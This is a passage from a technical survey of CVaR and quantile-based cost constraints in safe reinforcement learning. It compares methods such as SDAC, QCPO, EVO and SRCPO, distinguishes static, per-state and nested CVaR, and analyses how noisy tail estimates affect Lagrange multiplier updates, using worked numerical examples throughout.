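At $\alpha=0.02$, the target in Tangri and Calliess's experiments, the tail covers only half an atom. The estimate is then just the top atom, which is the VaR, so a designer who sets a CVaR limit is actually limiting the VaR. Using 100 atoms would put two in the tail, at levels 0.985 and 0.995, but only one outcome in 200 lies above the higher one. Extra atoms add little computation, but training them takes more episodes.

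### Accidents that bootstrapping loses

Coarse atoms cause larger errors when the critic trains on its own predictions. Suppose an episode has ten steps, and each step has a 1% chance of an accident that costs 100 and ends the episode. About 9.6% of episodes then contain an accident, so the true CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ is 95.6.

A critic with 25 atoms and one-step targets would estimate 0. The 1% chance of an accident at the last step is too small to move the top atom, so all 25 atoms are 0. One step earlier, the targets combine another 1% chance of an accident with next-state atoms that are all 0, so the result is again 0, and this repeats at every step back to the start. Each step introduces only a small error, but the errors add up, and the critic misses nearly all of the episode's risk.

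Kim and colleagues designed SDAC's critic to reduce bias from one-step targets. The critic also uses targets that include the actual costs of several steps before switching to predictions:

$$c_t+\gamma c_{t+1}+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}c_{t+n-1}+\gamma^n\theta_j(s_{t+n},a_{t+n}).$$

It mixes the targets for all $n$ with weights $(1-\kappa)\kappa^{n-1}$. Kim and colleagues call the mixture a TD(λ) target distribution. We write their λ as $\kappa$ because it plays the same role as $\kappa$ in generalised advantage estimation. At $\kappa=0$ only the one-step target remains, and at $\kappa=1$ the critic learns from the costs that followed.

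In the ten-step example, $\kappa=0.5$ still gives an estimate of 0, because accidents several steps away carry too little weight to bring the total to 2%. At $\kappa=1$, the top two atoms at the start equal 100 and the estimate rises to 80, much closer to 95.6. However, the targets are noisier because each one now depends on the outcome of a single episode.

Storing every possible target for every step would take too much memory, so SDAC builds the mixture backwards from the end of an episode. At each step, it takes the mixture from the following step, discounts it and adds the current cost. It then blends in the one-step targets, sorts the result and keeps a fixed number of quantiles, which is larger than the critic's number of atoms. Kim and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge to the true distribution if the number of atoms is infinite.

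They tested several values of $\kappa$ on a task where a simulated robot must reach goals without entering hazard zones. Constraint violations fell as $\kappa$ rose, which they attribute to lower bias, but the score fell too, which they attribute to higher variance. The drop in violations is only indirect evidence of lower bias, because a critic that overestimated costs would also reduce violations. Their separate toy example shows the trade-off between bias and variance in the target distribution itself.

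On four navigation tasks with $\alpha=0.25$ and five seeds, SDAC met the limit every time and averaged 1.78 times fewer violations than the second-best method. The version of TRC that reuses data, which has a similar constraint but no distributional critic, was usually less safe. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the critic. This is plausible, but the two methods also recover from violations differently.

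None of this tests a CVaR estimate, because SDAC doesn't constrain CVaR. It computes the mean and the second moment from its atoms,

$$\mathbb{E}[C]\approx\frac1M\sum_m\theta_m,\qquad \mathbb{E}[C^2]\approx\frac1M\sum_m\theta_m^2,$$

and limits the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. Taking both moments from the same atoms fixes one weakness of TRC, since the estimated variance can no longer be negative. But the method learns the shape of the distribution and then discards all of it except two numbers, so even a perfect critic would not turn its constraint into a CVaR limit. SDAC also trains on a replay buffer of steps taken by older policies, with weights to correct for the difference, so it is not strictly on-policy.

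### From a learned tail to a policy update

The algorithm can use an estimate of the tail to detect a violation of the limit, but to correct the violation, it must also identify which actions make the tail worse.

*WCSAC*, by Yang, Simão and colleagues, was one of the first deep methods to estimate the tail from a learned cost distribution. It used the Gaussian formula that TRC later adopted, and a later version learned quantiles. In their comparison, Kim and colleagues found that the later version's cost barely changed with $\alpha$, which they attributed to its averaging of per-state risks.

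*Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2022) presents QCPO, an algorithm built on PPO that limits the VaR. Like CVaR, the VaR is not an expected sum of per-step terms, so the usual policy gradient does not apply directly.

They solve this by reweighting the steps. The quantile at one state is approximately a weighted average of the immediate cost plus the quantile at the next state. A next state gets more weight when the rest of an episode from there is more likely to bring the total cost exactly to the quantile. Suppose a step with zero cost leads equally often to a safe state with a quantile of 20 and a risky state with a quantile of 60. If the relevant probability density is three times as high at the risky state, the weights are 0.5 and 1.5, and the estimated quantile is 50 instead of the plain average of 40.

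QCPO turns these weights into an additional cost at each step, which PPO can treat like any other cost. It computes the additional costs for the old policy and keeps them fixed during the update. This approximation is reasonable only while the new policy stays close to the old one. The proof also requires deterministic transitions and a smooth distribution of cost with no gaps. The accident-prone policy does not meet the last requirement, because its cost is always either 0 or 100.

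Jung and colleagues trained QCPO with 10 seeds on three navigation tasks, with a cost limit of 15 and target violation probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2. QCPO stayed close to both targets. PPO with a constraint on mean cost exceeded the cost limit in about 35% of episodes, and the Gaussian WCSAC met its target only on the simplest task. These tail fractions are moderate, so a batch contains plenty of episodes for estimating the tail.

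*CVaR-Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Leng and colleagues, 2024) presents CVaR-CPO, a method that limits the CVaR itself. The method starts from a bound on how much CVaR-related performance can differ between two policies, and uses that bound to state the problem as a trust-region update in an extended state space. It solves for the update with the Lagrangian method and estimates the CVaR-related value function from the quantiles of a learned cost distribution.

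To see how such pieces fit together, fix the auxiliary threshold $\eta$ and add the accumulated cost $y$ to the state. The excess $(C-\eta)^+$ then depends only on the final state, so it can serve as an ordinary cost charged at the end of the episode. The identity behind TRPO applies to its expectation and supplies a surrogate for nearby policies. A mean critic could learn this expectation, but its targets would be zero in most episodes. A quantile critic can instead predict the remaining cost and compute the excess from its atoms. Without discounting, this gives

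$$\mathbb{E}\left[(C-\eta)^+\mid s,y\right]\approx\frac1M\sum_m\left(y+\theta_m(s,y)-\eta\right)^+ .$$

If the threshold is 90 and the learned distribution has four equally likely atoms at 0, 10, 20 and 80, an agent that has already incurred a cost of 60 exceeds the threshold only at the last atom, by 50, so its expected excess is 12.5. With the same atoms but no cost so far, the expected excess is 0. Two agents in the same position can therefore have different risk estimates if they have incurred different costs, and each estimate is updated at every step rather than only at the end of the episode.

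Zhang and colleagues report that CVaR-CPO learned to satisfy the constraints on control tasks and performed comparably to most safe reinforcement learning methods. Tangri and Calliess found mixed results when they retested the method at $\alpha=0.02$.

Some algorithms estimate the tail of the cost distribution but don't use it to determine which actions to discourage. *Residual Whole-Body Control for Contact-Aware Humanoid Loco-Manipulation with Phase-Conditioned Motion Priors* describes a PPO controller for a humanoid robot with a quantile cost critic. The Lagrange multiplier follows a batch average of the critic's CVaR, but the policy update uses advantages for mean cost because the authors consider the direct CVaR gradient intractable. The learned tail therefore affects how strongly the update reduces cost, but not which costs it reduces. Meng and colleagues' C-PPO had the same weakness.

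### Extending the tail with a curve

When the top atoms have too few data, an algorithm can fit a curve to better-known parts of the distribution and read the extreme quantiles from that. QCPO does this because its weights require a probability density. Jung and colleagues fit a Weibull tail to the highest quantiles that the critic predicts:

$$\mathbb{P}(C>x)=\exp\left\{-(x/\beta)^{w}\right\}.$$

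Neural networks predict the Weibull scale $\beta$ and shape $w$ for each state. The shape sets how quickly the tail thins out. Suppose the critic puts the 0.8 quantile at 10 and the 0.9 quantile at 20. A Weibull curve through both points puts the 0.99 quantile at about 76, while a Gaussian curve puts it at 44. Data up to the 0.9 quantile can't show which is right, so the estimate of the 0.99 quantile depends on the choice of curve.

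Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, justify their curve with extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large values. Under broad conditions, the amounts by which a random quantity exceeds a threshold approach a generalised Pareto distribution as the threshold rises:

$$H(x)=1-\left(1+\frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a scale, distinct from the standard deviation in earlier sections, and $\xi$ sets how heavy the tail is. The algorithm, EVO, places the threshold at the mean cost, fits $H$ to the costs above it by maximum likelihood and requires

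$$\mathbb{E}[C]+q_H\le d,$$

where $q_H$ is a high quantile of the fitted excess. The left-hand side is an estimated quantile of the total cost, so EVO limits a VaR and not a CVaR.

The theory supports the Pareto curve only above high thresholds, and the mean is a low threshold. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the fit can be poor when extreme and normal costs are too similar, and suggest transforming the costs first. On costs collected in training, they found that the Pareto curve fitted better than a Gaussian by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. That test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so it checks the far tail only weakly. A curve can badly misplace the worst 1% of episodes and still show a gap of only 0.01 there.

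In Gao and colleagues' surrogate problem, only the mean cost depends on the new policy through an advantage term. The fitted quantile $q_H$ lowers the cost limit from $d$ to $d-q_H$. Each update is therefore close to a CPO update with the lower limit, and does not directly favor actions that thin the tail.

### What extreme value theory buys

Gao and colleagues claim that EVO's quantile estimates have lower variance than those from quantile regression. Their theorem compares two estimates that use the same number of samples, but EVO fits the tail only to episodes that cost more than the mean. If 20% of episodes do, 100 episodes provide 20 samples for the fit. For the 0.98 quantile, the theorem's formula makes EVO's variance 82% lower, but correcting for the smaller sample reduces that advantage to about 8%.

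Fitting a curve to the excesses can estimate a tail quantile more precisely than the plain sample quantile does, if the curve has the right form. If the excesses follow a Pareto distribution with $\sigma=10$ and $\xi=0.5$, the 0.98 quantile lies 43 above the mean. With 100 episodes, large-sample theory gives a standard error of about 18 for the fitted quantile and 22 for the sample quantile. Even the smaller error is large compared with a limit of 25.

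EVO adds samples from earlier policies to reduce this noise. It corrects them by multiplying each old cost by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, which preserves the mean but not the tail. Suppose an old policy caused accidents with a cost of 100 in 10% of episodes, and the new one causes half as many. The correction reduces the cost of each stored accident to 50 but leaves the accident frequency at 10%. The mean is still correct at 5, but the 0.98 quantile comes out as 50 instead of 100. Weighting the samples by the ratio instead of scaling their costs would avoid this error.

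EVO also replays extreme samples more often. A sample's priority is the sum of its quantile levels under two Pareto fits, one for reward and one for cost. A sample at level 0.95 in both is replayed 9.5 times as often as one at level 0.1 in both. Training therefore includes more rare events, but without a correction, anything learned from these samples will overstate how common such events are.

Gao and colleagues also prove a bound on constraint violation and say that a suitable margin guarantees zero violations. The guarantee applies to the expected cost after an update, not to individual episodes. It requires $q_H$ to be at least as large as CPO's worst-case overshoot, which is about 140 when $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$ and the largest expected cost advantage is 0.1. With a limit of 25, the margin would push the permitted mean cost below zero, so no policy could satisfy the constraint.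 A second theorem shows that EVO has a lower violation probability than methods that constrain the mean, if the Pareto fit is correct.

EVO trained with six seeds on navigation and locomotion tasks with a cost limit of 25. On the navigation tasks, its cost quickly fell below the limit and stayed there. On the locomotion tasks, it was below the limit throughout. CPO exceeded the limit on one goal-reaching task, and WCSAC exceeded it on two other tasks, one where a car drives in a circle and one where a two-legged robot has a speed limit. EVO's reward was comparable to CPO's and higher than that of the more cautious methods. The plots compare average cost with the limit, so "zero constraint violation" does not mean that no episode exceeded it. A method that aims for an average cost somewhat below the limit should do well on this measure even if its tail estimate is rough.

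Two further tests are more informative about the fit. Removing the old samples made the fitted distribution more variable. Ten samples were enough for EVO to meet the limit consistently on one task, but another task needed more than 20. With a constant margin instead of the Pareto one, EVO still satisfied the constraint but earned less reward, which suggests that adapting the margin to the data is useful.

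### Looking at the tail more often

*Tail-Safe Hedging* (Zhang, 2025) uses a learned distribution to hedge positions in a stock index and its volatility. Its method, Tail-Safe, combines PPO with an implicit quantile network. This critic takes a quantile level as input and returns the corresponding value, so it has no fixed set of atoms. To estimate CVaR, the algorithm draws random quantile levels and averages the predictions for those in the tail.

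Drawing quantile levels at random gives noisy tail estimates when $\alpha$ is small. With 32 levels and $\alpha=0.05$, an average of 1.6 fall in the tail, and 19% of the time none do. Tail-Safe's "tail-coverage controller" monitors the share of levels in the tail and shifts the sampling towards the tail when that share gets too small. This reduces the sampling noise, but it cannot make the network's prediction at the 0.99 level more accurate, because that depends on how many severe losses the training data contain.

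Tail-Safe includes CVaR in its objective but sets no limit on it. Its hard limits apply to individual trades. Before each trade, a separate optimisation step finds the permitted trade closest to the one the policy proposed. Zhang reports smaller tail losses without a loss of typical performance, and no broken trading limits whenever that step had a solution. All the tests used synthetic markets with simplified execution. Zhang chose this to isolate the method, but real market crashes may produce extreme losses that the simulator never generates.

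### The noise that remains

Tangri and Calliess studied how noisy a CVaR constraint becomes as its tail fraction $\alpha$ shrinks. They measured noise by relative variance, which is the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. They prove that the relative variance of estimates made directly from $N$ episodes grows in proportion to $1/(\alpha N)$. Estimating CVaR over the worst fiftieth of episodes instead of the worst tenth therefore takes about five times as many episodes for the same relative accuracy.

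The proof does not cover critics, so a learned distribution could in principle avoid this rule by sharing information between states. Tangri and Calliess tested this on their IcyLake grid world with 30 seeds, using advantage estimates that depend on critics. The relative variance of CVaR-CPO's constraint and of its gradient still rose as the tail fraction fell, while Canary's stayed flat. The learned distribution therefore did not make up for the missing tail episodes in this small environment, though the result may not hold for every critic.

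## Is the limit on whole episodes or on each state?

Papers on safe reinforcement learning use "CVaR constraint" for at least three quantities, depending on whether the tail is taken over whole episodes, over the future from each state, or again at every step. Even a critic with no estimation error may therefore estimate a different quantity from the one the designer wants to limit.

### Three quantities with one name

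The quantity used so far, $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)$, is called static CVaR. It is the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of all episodes, whatever state they start in.

Per-state CVaR only looks ahead. If $C_t$ is the cost from step $t$ to the end of the episode, discounted back to step $t$, then the per-state CVaR is

$$v_\alpha(s)=\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C_t\mid s_t=s).$$

Every state has its own value, so a method with a single constraint has to combine these values, usually by averaging them over starting states or all visited states.

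Nested CVaR applies the measure again at every step, to the cost of that step plus the nested CVaR of what follows:

$$n_\alpha(s_t)=\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\left(c_t+\gamma\,n_\alpha(s_{t+1})\mid s_t\right).$$

If the starting state is random, one more CVaR over $n_\alpha(s_0)$ gives the value for the whole problem.

At $\alpha=1$, CVaR is the mean, so static CVaR, nested CVaR and the average over starting states are all equal. The following examples show how much they can differ at $\alpha=0.5$.

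- **Two layouts.** Half of the episodes start in a layout that always costs 0, and half start in one that always costs 40.
- **A costly branch.** With probability 0.4 the agent enters a branch that always costs 100. Otherwise it enters one that costs 100 with probability 1/6 and 0 the rest of the time.
- **A mild branch.** With equal odds the agent enters a branch that always costs 10, or one that costs 100 with probability 1/4 and 0 the rest of the time.

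| Example | Static | Average of per-state values | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layouts | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| A costly branch | 100 | 60 | 86.7 |
| A mild branch | 32.5 | 30 | 50 |

The per-state values here are those of the layouts or branches. In the first example, nothing is random once the layout is known, so the per-state values are 0 and 40, with an average of 20. The worst half of all episodes come from the second layout, and each has a cost of 40. The policy would therefore meet a limit of 25 on the average but exceed the same limit on static CVaR.

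The average of per-state CVaR over starting states is never higher than static CVaR. In the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, static CVaR uses one threshold $\eta$ for all episodes. The average uses the best threshold for each starting state, which can lower the result but not raise it.

Averaging over all visited states can give an even lower value, because late states have little cost left to come. If each of an episode's ten steps always costs 10, its static CVaR is 100, but the remaining cost falls from 100 at the first state to 10 at the last, averaging 55.

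Nested CVaR can be higher or lower than static CVaR, so a nested limit is not always the more cautious choice. With the costly branch, half of all episodes cost 100, so static CVaR is 100. The nested calculation first replaces the second branch with its own CVaR of 33.3. The worst half of outcomes is then a 0.4 share at 100 and a 0.1 share at 33.3, which gives a nested CVaR of 86.7. With the mild branch, the second branch has a CVaR of 50 and fills the worst half by itself, so nested CVaR is 50. Static CVaR replaces the clean episodes in that branch with episodes that cost 10, which gives 32.5.

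### Which quantity each method limits

TRC constrains static CVaR, subject to its Gaussian assumption. Kim and Oh average the mean cost and the mean squared cost over starting states before computing a variance, so differences between starting states count towards the risk. For the two layouts, the mean and standard deviation are both 20, and the Gaussian formula gives 36. Applying the formula to each layout and then averaging would give only 20, because the cost doesn't vary within either layout.

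CPPO, by Ying and colleagues, also constrains a static CVaR, computed on the reward of whole episodes. The policies in both methods depend only on the current state, which limits their ability to satisfy the constraint.

CVaR-CPO also appears to target static CVaR. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, group what is probably this method with CPPO as methods that estimate CVaR with an auxiliary variable. They also credit the method's paper with the observation that a risk-constrained problem needs a history-dependent policy, which fits CVaR-CPO's use of an extended state space.

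Methods whose critics are conditioned on a state and an action use per-state CVaR. Averaging the top quantiles of such a critic gives the CVaR of the future cost, excluding any cost the agent has already incurred. This differs from nested CVaR because the critic passes the whole distribution back from step to step, and the calculation takes the tail only once. Kim and colleagues place WCSAC in this group.

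*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) presents SL-SAC, an off-policy algorithm that uses two of the quantities at once. Its policy update subtracts $\lambda$ times the critic's CVaR for each state and action. It adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ using the CVaR of the total costs of recent episodes, a static quantity, so that errors in the critic cannot hide a violation.

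The combination makes some sense, because if training settles with a steady, positive multiplier, the recent episodes must be close to the static limit. But the policy update doesn't distinguish the states that belong to high-cost episodes from the rest, so it may meet the limit by giving up reward in the wrong states.

Keswani and colleagues also prove that the critic's CVaR is off by at most its root-mean-square quantile error divided by $\sqrt\alpha$. With a quantile error of 5 and $\alpha=0.1$, the CVaR could be off by up to 15.8. The theorem covers the cost from a given state and action, so it doesn't bound the error in the CVaR of whole episodes with random starts.

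The constraint that Lee and colleagues place on individual time steps uses a fourth quantity, chosen to capture risk at every stage. It depends on how often each per-step cost occurs, but not on how those costs are distributed across episodes. Take 100-step episodes without discounting. Under one policy, each step independently costs 1 with probability 0.1, so the static CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ is about 15.5. Under another, a tenth of the episodes cost 1 at every step and the rest cost nothing, so the static CVaR is 100. The worst tenth of steps cost 1 each under both policies, so the per-step measure, scaled up to a full episode, is 100 for both.

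The scaled-up value is never below static CVaR, because for any threshold the per-step excesses add up to at least the excess of the total. A policy that actually meets the limit of Lee and colleagues therefore also meets the same limit on the discounted cost of whole episodes. But in a case like the first policy, their limit is more than six times as strict as a static one.

### Plans that the agent would later reject

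Suppose the first step of an episode costs either 0 or 100 with equal probability, and the agent then reaches the same state either way. There it can take a safe action that always costs 20, or a gamble that costs 60 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise.

When static CVaR is measured from the start at $\alpha=0.5$, the worst half of episodes are exactly those that began with a cost of 100, because the second step can't raise the total for the others above 60. Every continuation after a first cost of 100 is in the tail, so only the mean of the second cost matters. The gamble's mean is 15, so gambling is the best plan, with a static CVaR of 115 compared with 120 for the safe action.

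When the agent arrives and applies CVaR at the same $\alpha$ to the remaining cost, the gamble scores 30 and the safe action 20. The agent now prefers the safe action and would abandon its plan. This is called time inconsistency, because the agent rejects a plan it chose earlier under the same criterion, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Mean cost doesn't have this problem, because the best continuation is the same at the start as on arrival.

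In this example, an agent that minimises CVaR in each state ends up with a static CVaR of 120, when 115 was possible. Minimising CVaR state by state therefore doesn't always minimise it over the whole episode.

The cost already incurred can also change which action is best. Suppose the first step is the same, but the agent then chooses between a fast route, which earns 10 extra reward and has a cost of 50, and a slow route, which has no cost. The static CVaR at $\alpha=0.5$ must be at most 100.

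An agent that tracks its accumulated cost takes the fast route after a zero-cost first step, for a total of 50, and the slow route after a costly one, for a total of 100. The worst half of its episodes cost exactly 100, so it meets the limit, and it earns an extra 5 on average. An agent that observes only the current state has to behave the same way in both cases. If it takes the fast route with probability $p$, its static CVaR is $100+50p$, so it meets the limit only if it never takes the fast route.

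A standard PPO policy chooses actions from the current state alone, so it can't take into account earlier costs in the episode unless the state records them. It can still satisfy a static limit, and the limit's meaning doesn't change, but the policy may have to be careful in every episode to be careful in the ones that need it. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) state in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that some policy that depends only on the current state is always optimal for an expected-reward objective, but there may be no such policy for VaR or CVaR.

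### Adding the accumulated cost to the state

To fix this, the policy and its critics take the accumulated cost $y_t$ as an extra input. With the threshold $\eta$ fixed, the excess $(C-\eta)^+$ is an ordinary cost at the end of the episode, as in the previous section. The policy then needs only $s_t$ and $y_t$, not the rest of the history.

Without discounting, the useful number is the remaining allowance $\eta-y_t$. In the two-route example, the best threshold is 100. If the first step has a cost of 0, the allowance stays at 100 and the fast route creates no excess. If the first step has a cost of 100, the allowance falls to 0 and the fast route creates an excess of 50.

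With discounting, the agent also needs $\gamma^t$ as an input, because later costs count for less. At $\gamma=0.99$, a cost of 50 after 100 steps adds only 18.3 to the discounted total. If $\eta$ changes during training, it should be an input too, or the critic will keep predicting excesses over an old threshold.

Hau and colleagues trace the idea of tracking the accumulated total through work that includes Bäuerle and Ott (2011) and Chow and Ghavamzadeh's 2014 algorithm. Canary adds the same total to its state and uses it to estimate a variance. In distributional reinforcement learning, *Beyond CVaR* (2025) defines its values on the state, the reward accumulated so far and the current discount weight. Lim and Malik (2022), whom Tangri and Calliess cite, also use a learned distribution, but they optimise CVaR as an objective instead of limiting it.

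Because $y_t$ is continuous, adding it to the state turns even a problem with a handful of states into one with infinitely many. This is the usual objection, and it is serious for exact methods, which have to compute a value for every state. A neural network needs only one or two more inputs, but it still has to learn how to act at high values of $y_t$, which a mostly safe policy rarely reaches.

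### Tracking a tail fraction instead

Another approach carries forward the tail fraction $\alpha$, because it always lies between 0 and 1. At each new state, the algorithm adjusts $\alpha$ to reflect how much of the overall tail comes from that state. Chow, Tamar and colleagues proposed this in a 2015 paper separate from their work on percentile constraints, and many others adopted it.

For a fixed policy, the method is exact. The static CVaR of a reward equals the lowest value that an imaginary adversary can reach by shifting probability between the next states. Each next state's CVaR is evaluated at a fraction adjusted to match the shift. To find the best policy, the 2015 algorithm chooses the best action in each state for every possible adjustment.

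Hau and colleagues show with a small example that this last step fails. The example uses rewards instead of costs, so higher is better, and sets $\alpha=0.5$. Half of the episodes start in a state that gives a reward of 10. The other half start in a state where the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6.

With the sure reward, the worst half of episodes return 0. With the bet, the worst half consist of the losses and some of the episodes that return 10, for an average of −14. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, and Hau and colleagues show that randomising between the actions can't improve on it. The decomposition gives 4 because it lets the agent choose after the adversary has shifted the probabilities. The agent then bets under some shifts and takes the sure reward under others, whereas a real policy is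 fixed beforehand.

A finer grid of tail fractions does not remove the error, which is dangerous for a constraint. If a designer required a CVaR of at least 2, the decomposition would wrongly imply that some policy could meet the requirement. Hau and colleagues prove that a similar decomposition does work for VaR, because adjusting the fractions is also a maximisation and can therefore happen before or after choosing the action. They also note that their counterexample does not affect methods based on accumulated reward.

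### SRCPO's two levels

Tracking the accumulated cost solves the problem for a fixed threshold $\eta$, but the right threshold still has to be found. CPPO and similar methods adjust $\eta$ gradually while the policy trains. Kim and colleagues note that such methods guarantee convergence only to a local optimum.

Let the limit be 25 at $\alpha=0.1$. One policy costs 100 in 2.5% of episodes and 0 in the rest, and another costs exactly 25 every time. Both have a static CVaR of 25. The expression that the threshold formula minimises takes these values:

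| Threshold η | Rare accidents | Constant cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 250 |
| 12.5 | 34.4 | 137.5 |
| 25 | 43.8 | 25 |

Each policy meets the limit at one end of the range, but neither meets it in the middle. If training has reached the first policy with $\eta$ near 0, it can't move gradually to the second without passing through thresholds at which both policies violate the limit, even if the second earns far more reward.

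Kim and colleagues' algorithm, spectral-risk-constrained policy optimisation (SRCPO), separates the two searches. It covers spectral risk measures, which average the quantiles of cost with weights that increase towards the worst outcomes. CVaR is the case that weights all outcomes in the worst fraction $\alpha$ equally and gives the rest no weight.

The inner level fixes a function $g$ and trains a policy for it. For CVaR, $g(x)=(x-\eta)^+/\alpha$. The state includes the past cost and the discount weight, and a distributional critic estimates the expected value of $g(C)$. The exact identity behind TRPO holds for this expected value, so SRCPO can compute a correct policy gradient. When the policy meets the constraints, SRCPO updates it to raise reward. Otherwise, SRCPO updates it mainly to meet the constraints it violates.

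The outer level searches for the best $g$. CVaR needs only one threshold, but a general spectrum's weight function has to be approximated with $M$ steps, which takes $M-1$ thresholds. The resulting error is at most $C_{\max}\sigma(1)/((1-\gamma)M)$, where $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost per step and $\sigma(1)$ is the weight on the worst outcome. With $C_{\max}=1$, $\sigma(1)=10$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is still 10 at $M=100$, so a tight guarantee requires many thresholds.

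SRCPO learns a probability distribution over the thresholds instead of following a gradient in them, because the outer problem may not be convex. It trains policies for thresholds drawn from this distribution, then shifts the distribution towards the thresholds whose policies earn the most reward within the limits. In the table above, such a search could try thresholds near 0 and near 25 without passing through the values in between.

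*Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes* (2020) had already split the problem into an inner and an outer part and studied when the outer part has a solution. Kim and colleagues say it gave no method for finding that solution. They prove that SRCPO converges to an optimum when there are finitely many augmented states and actions and some policy stays strictly within the limits. The proof doesn't extend to neural networks. On continuous control tasks, they report that SRCPO earned the highest reward among the risk-constrained methods that satisfied the constraints.

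### The case for nested measures

Nested CVaR avoids time inconsistency. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a proof that the only time-consistent risk measures are those built by iterating static ones. The agent can plan backwards from the end of the episode, and a plan that is best at the start remains best later. The policy doesn't need the accumulated cost or a threshold.

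The choice also depends on what behaviour is acceptable. Under static CVaR, the optimal policy was to gamble once an episode had gone badly and to take the costly route when it had gone well. If the cost is wear on a single machine, this balancing is reasonable. If each stage of an episode puts different people at risk, a safe first stage doesn't justify a dangerous second one, and a designer may prefer a criterion that ignores the cost already incurred.

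The main objection to nested CVaR is that it grows with the number of random steps. In the earlier case of 100 independent steps that each cost 1 with probability 0.1, every step has a CVaR of 1 at $\alpha=0.1$, so the nested value is 100, while the static value is 15.5. A total of 100 occurs only if every step incurs the cost, which has a probability of $10^{-100}$.

A designer could compensate by choosing a larger $\alpha$ for each step. In this example, an $\alpha$ of about 0.65 would give the same 15.5, but the right value depends on the length of the episode and on how costs are related, so the designer would have to recalculate it for each task. A nested limit can also be laxer than a static one at the same $\alpha$, as the costly branch showed. A nested limit of 90 would accept that policy, although half of its episodes cost 100.

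Nested CVaR is also harder to measure because it can't be calculated by sorting finished episodes by total cost. The older approach simulates several continuations from each visited state. *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead trains networks on full episodes to predict the risk, which takes less memory and computation. It minimises a nested measure but sets no limit on it. Checking a nested limit would therefore require either extra simulations or trust in a learned network, whereas a static limit can be checked by running the trained policy many times and averaging the costs of the worst episodes.

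## What do noisy tail estimates do to the Lagrange multiplier?

A designer can measure static CVaR accurately by running a finished policy thousands of times. During training, the Lagrange multiplier has to react after every batch, which may hold 20 episodes with only two in the tail. Its update is

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\left(0,\ \lambda+\ell\left(\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha-d\right)\right),$$

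where $\ell$ is the step size and $\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha$ is the estimate from the latest batch, called a reading below. This rule can misbehave even when every reading is exact, because the policy takes time to respond.

### The delay in the loop

Suppose the limit is 25, the step size is 0.05, and the effects of reward and cost on the policy balance at $\lambda=1$. Each policy update lowers the CVaR by $5(\lambda-1)$, so the CVaR rises when $\lambda$ is below 1. Training starts at $\lambda=1$ with a CVaR of 45.

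| Update | New λ | CVaR after the policy update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 2.75 | 31.3 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 20.9 |
| 4 | 2.86 | 11.6 |
| 6 | 1.23 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 0 | 13.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 28.5 |
| 13 | 0.56 | 34.9 |

The multiplier rises while the readings exceed the limit, so it peaks just as the policy becomes compliant. It then takes several updates to come down, and meanwhile the policy gives up reward to reach a CVaR of 4.6. By then $\lambda$ is falling toward zero, and the policy breaks the limit again. Stopping training after update 6 would produce a very cautious policy, while stopping after update 13 would produce one that is 40% over the limit.

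*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reports this pattern in experiments that limited the expected cost of simulated robots. The cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. Engineers know the pattern from integral control, in which a controller responds to the sum of past errors, and the multiplier update computes such a sum.

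### How much the readings vary

If the algorithm knows the VaR, the standard error of a CVaR estimate from $N$ episodes is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}\left[(C-\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha)^+\right]}}{\alpha\sqrt N}.$$

It also holds approximately for a refitted threshold in large batches. For Gaussian costs with a standard deviation of 10 and batches of 20, the standard error is 2.2 for the mean cost and 4.3 for the CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$.

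A policy of this kind with a mean cost of 50 has a CVaR of 67.5. If the limit is also 67.5, $\lambda$ should stay constant. Five plausible successive estimates of the CVaR are 71, 62, 70, 75 and 66. With a step size of 0.05, they move $\lambda$ from 1 to 1.18, 0.90, 1.03, 1.40 and then 1.33. The weight on cost has risen by about a third, although the policy has not changed.

Because $\lambda$ cannot go below zero, noise in the tail estimate can only raise it when it is at 0. For this policy, a single update from zero raises $\lambda$ by 0.09 on average, even if the policy needs no penalty.

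Rare accidents make the CVaR estimate noisier. A policy whose accidents cost 100 and occur in 2.5% of episodes exactly meets a CVaR limit of 25 at $\alpha=0.1$. If the algorithm refits the threshold to each batch of 20 episodes, the estimate is 0 in 60% of batches, 50 in 31% and 100 in 9%. With a step size of 0.01, $\lambda$ therefore falls by 0.25 after most batches and occasionally rises by 0.75.

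In CPPO, the limit is noisy too, because Ying and colleagues recompute it each epoch from the worst episodes of the previous one. If the limit is the average of the worst fifth and costs are Gaussian as above, the limit has a standard error of 3.4. The gap used to update $\lambda$ then has a standard error of 5.5 instead of 4.3.

### A biased reading moves the limit

Random errors partly cancel over many updates, because the multiplier adds them up. Bias accumulates instead. Since the floor at zero can only raise $\lambda$, after $n$ updates

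$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_i\ \le\ d+\frac{\lambda_n-\lambda_0}{n\,\ell}.$$

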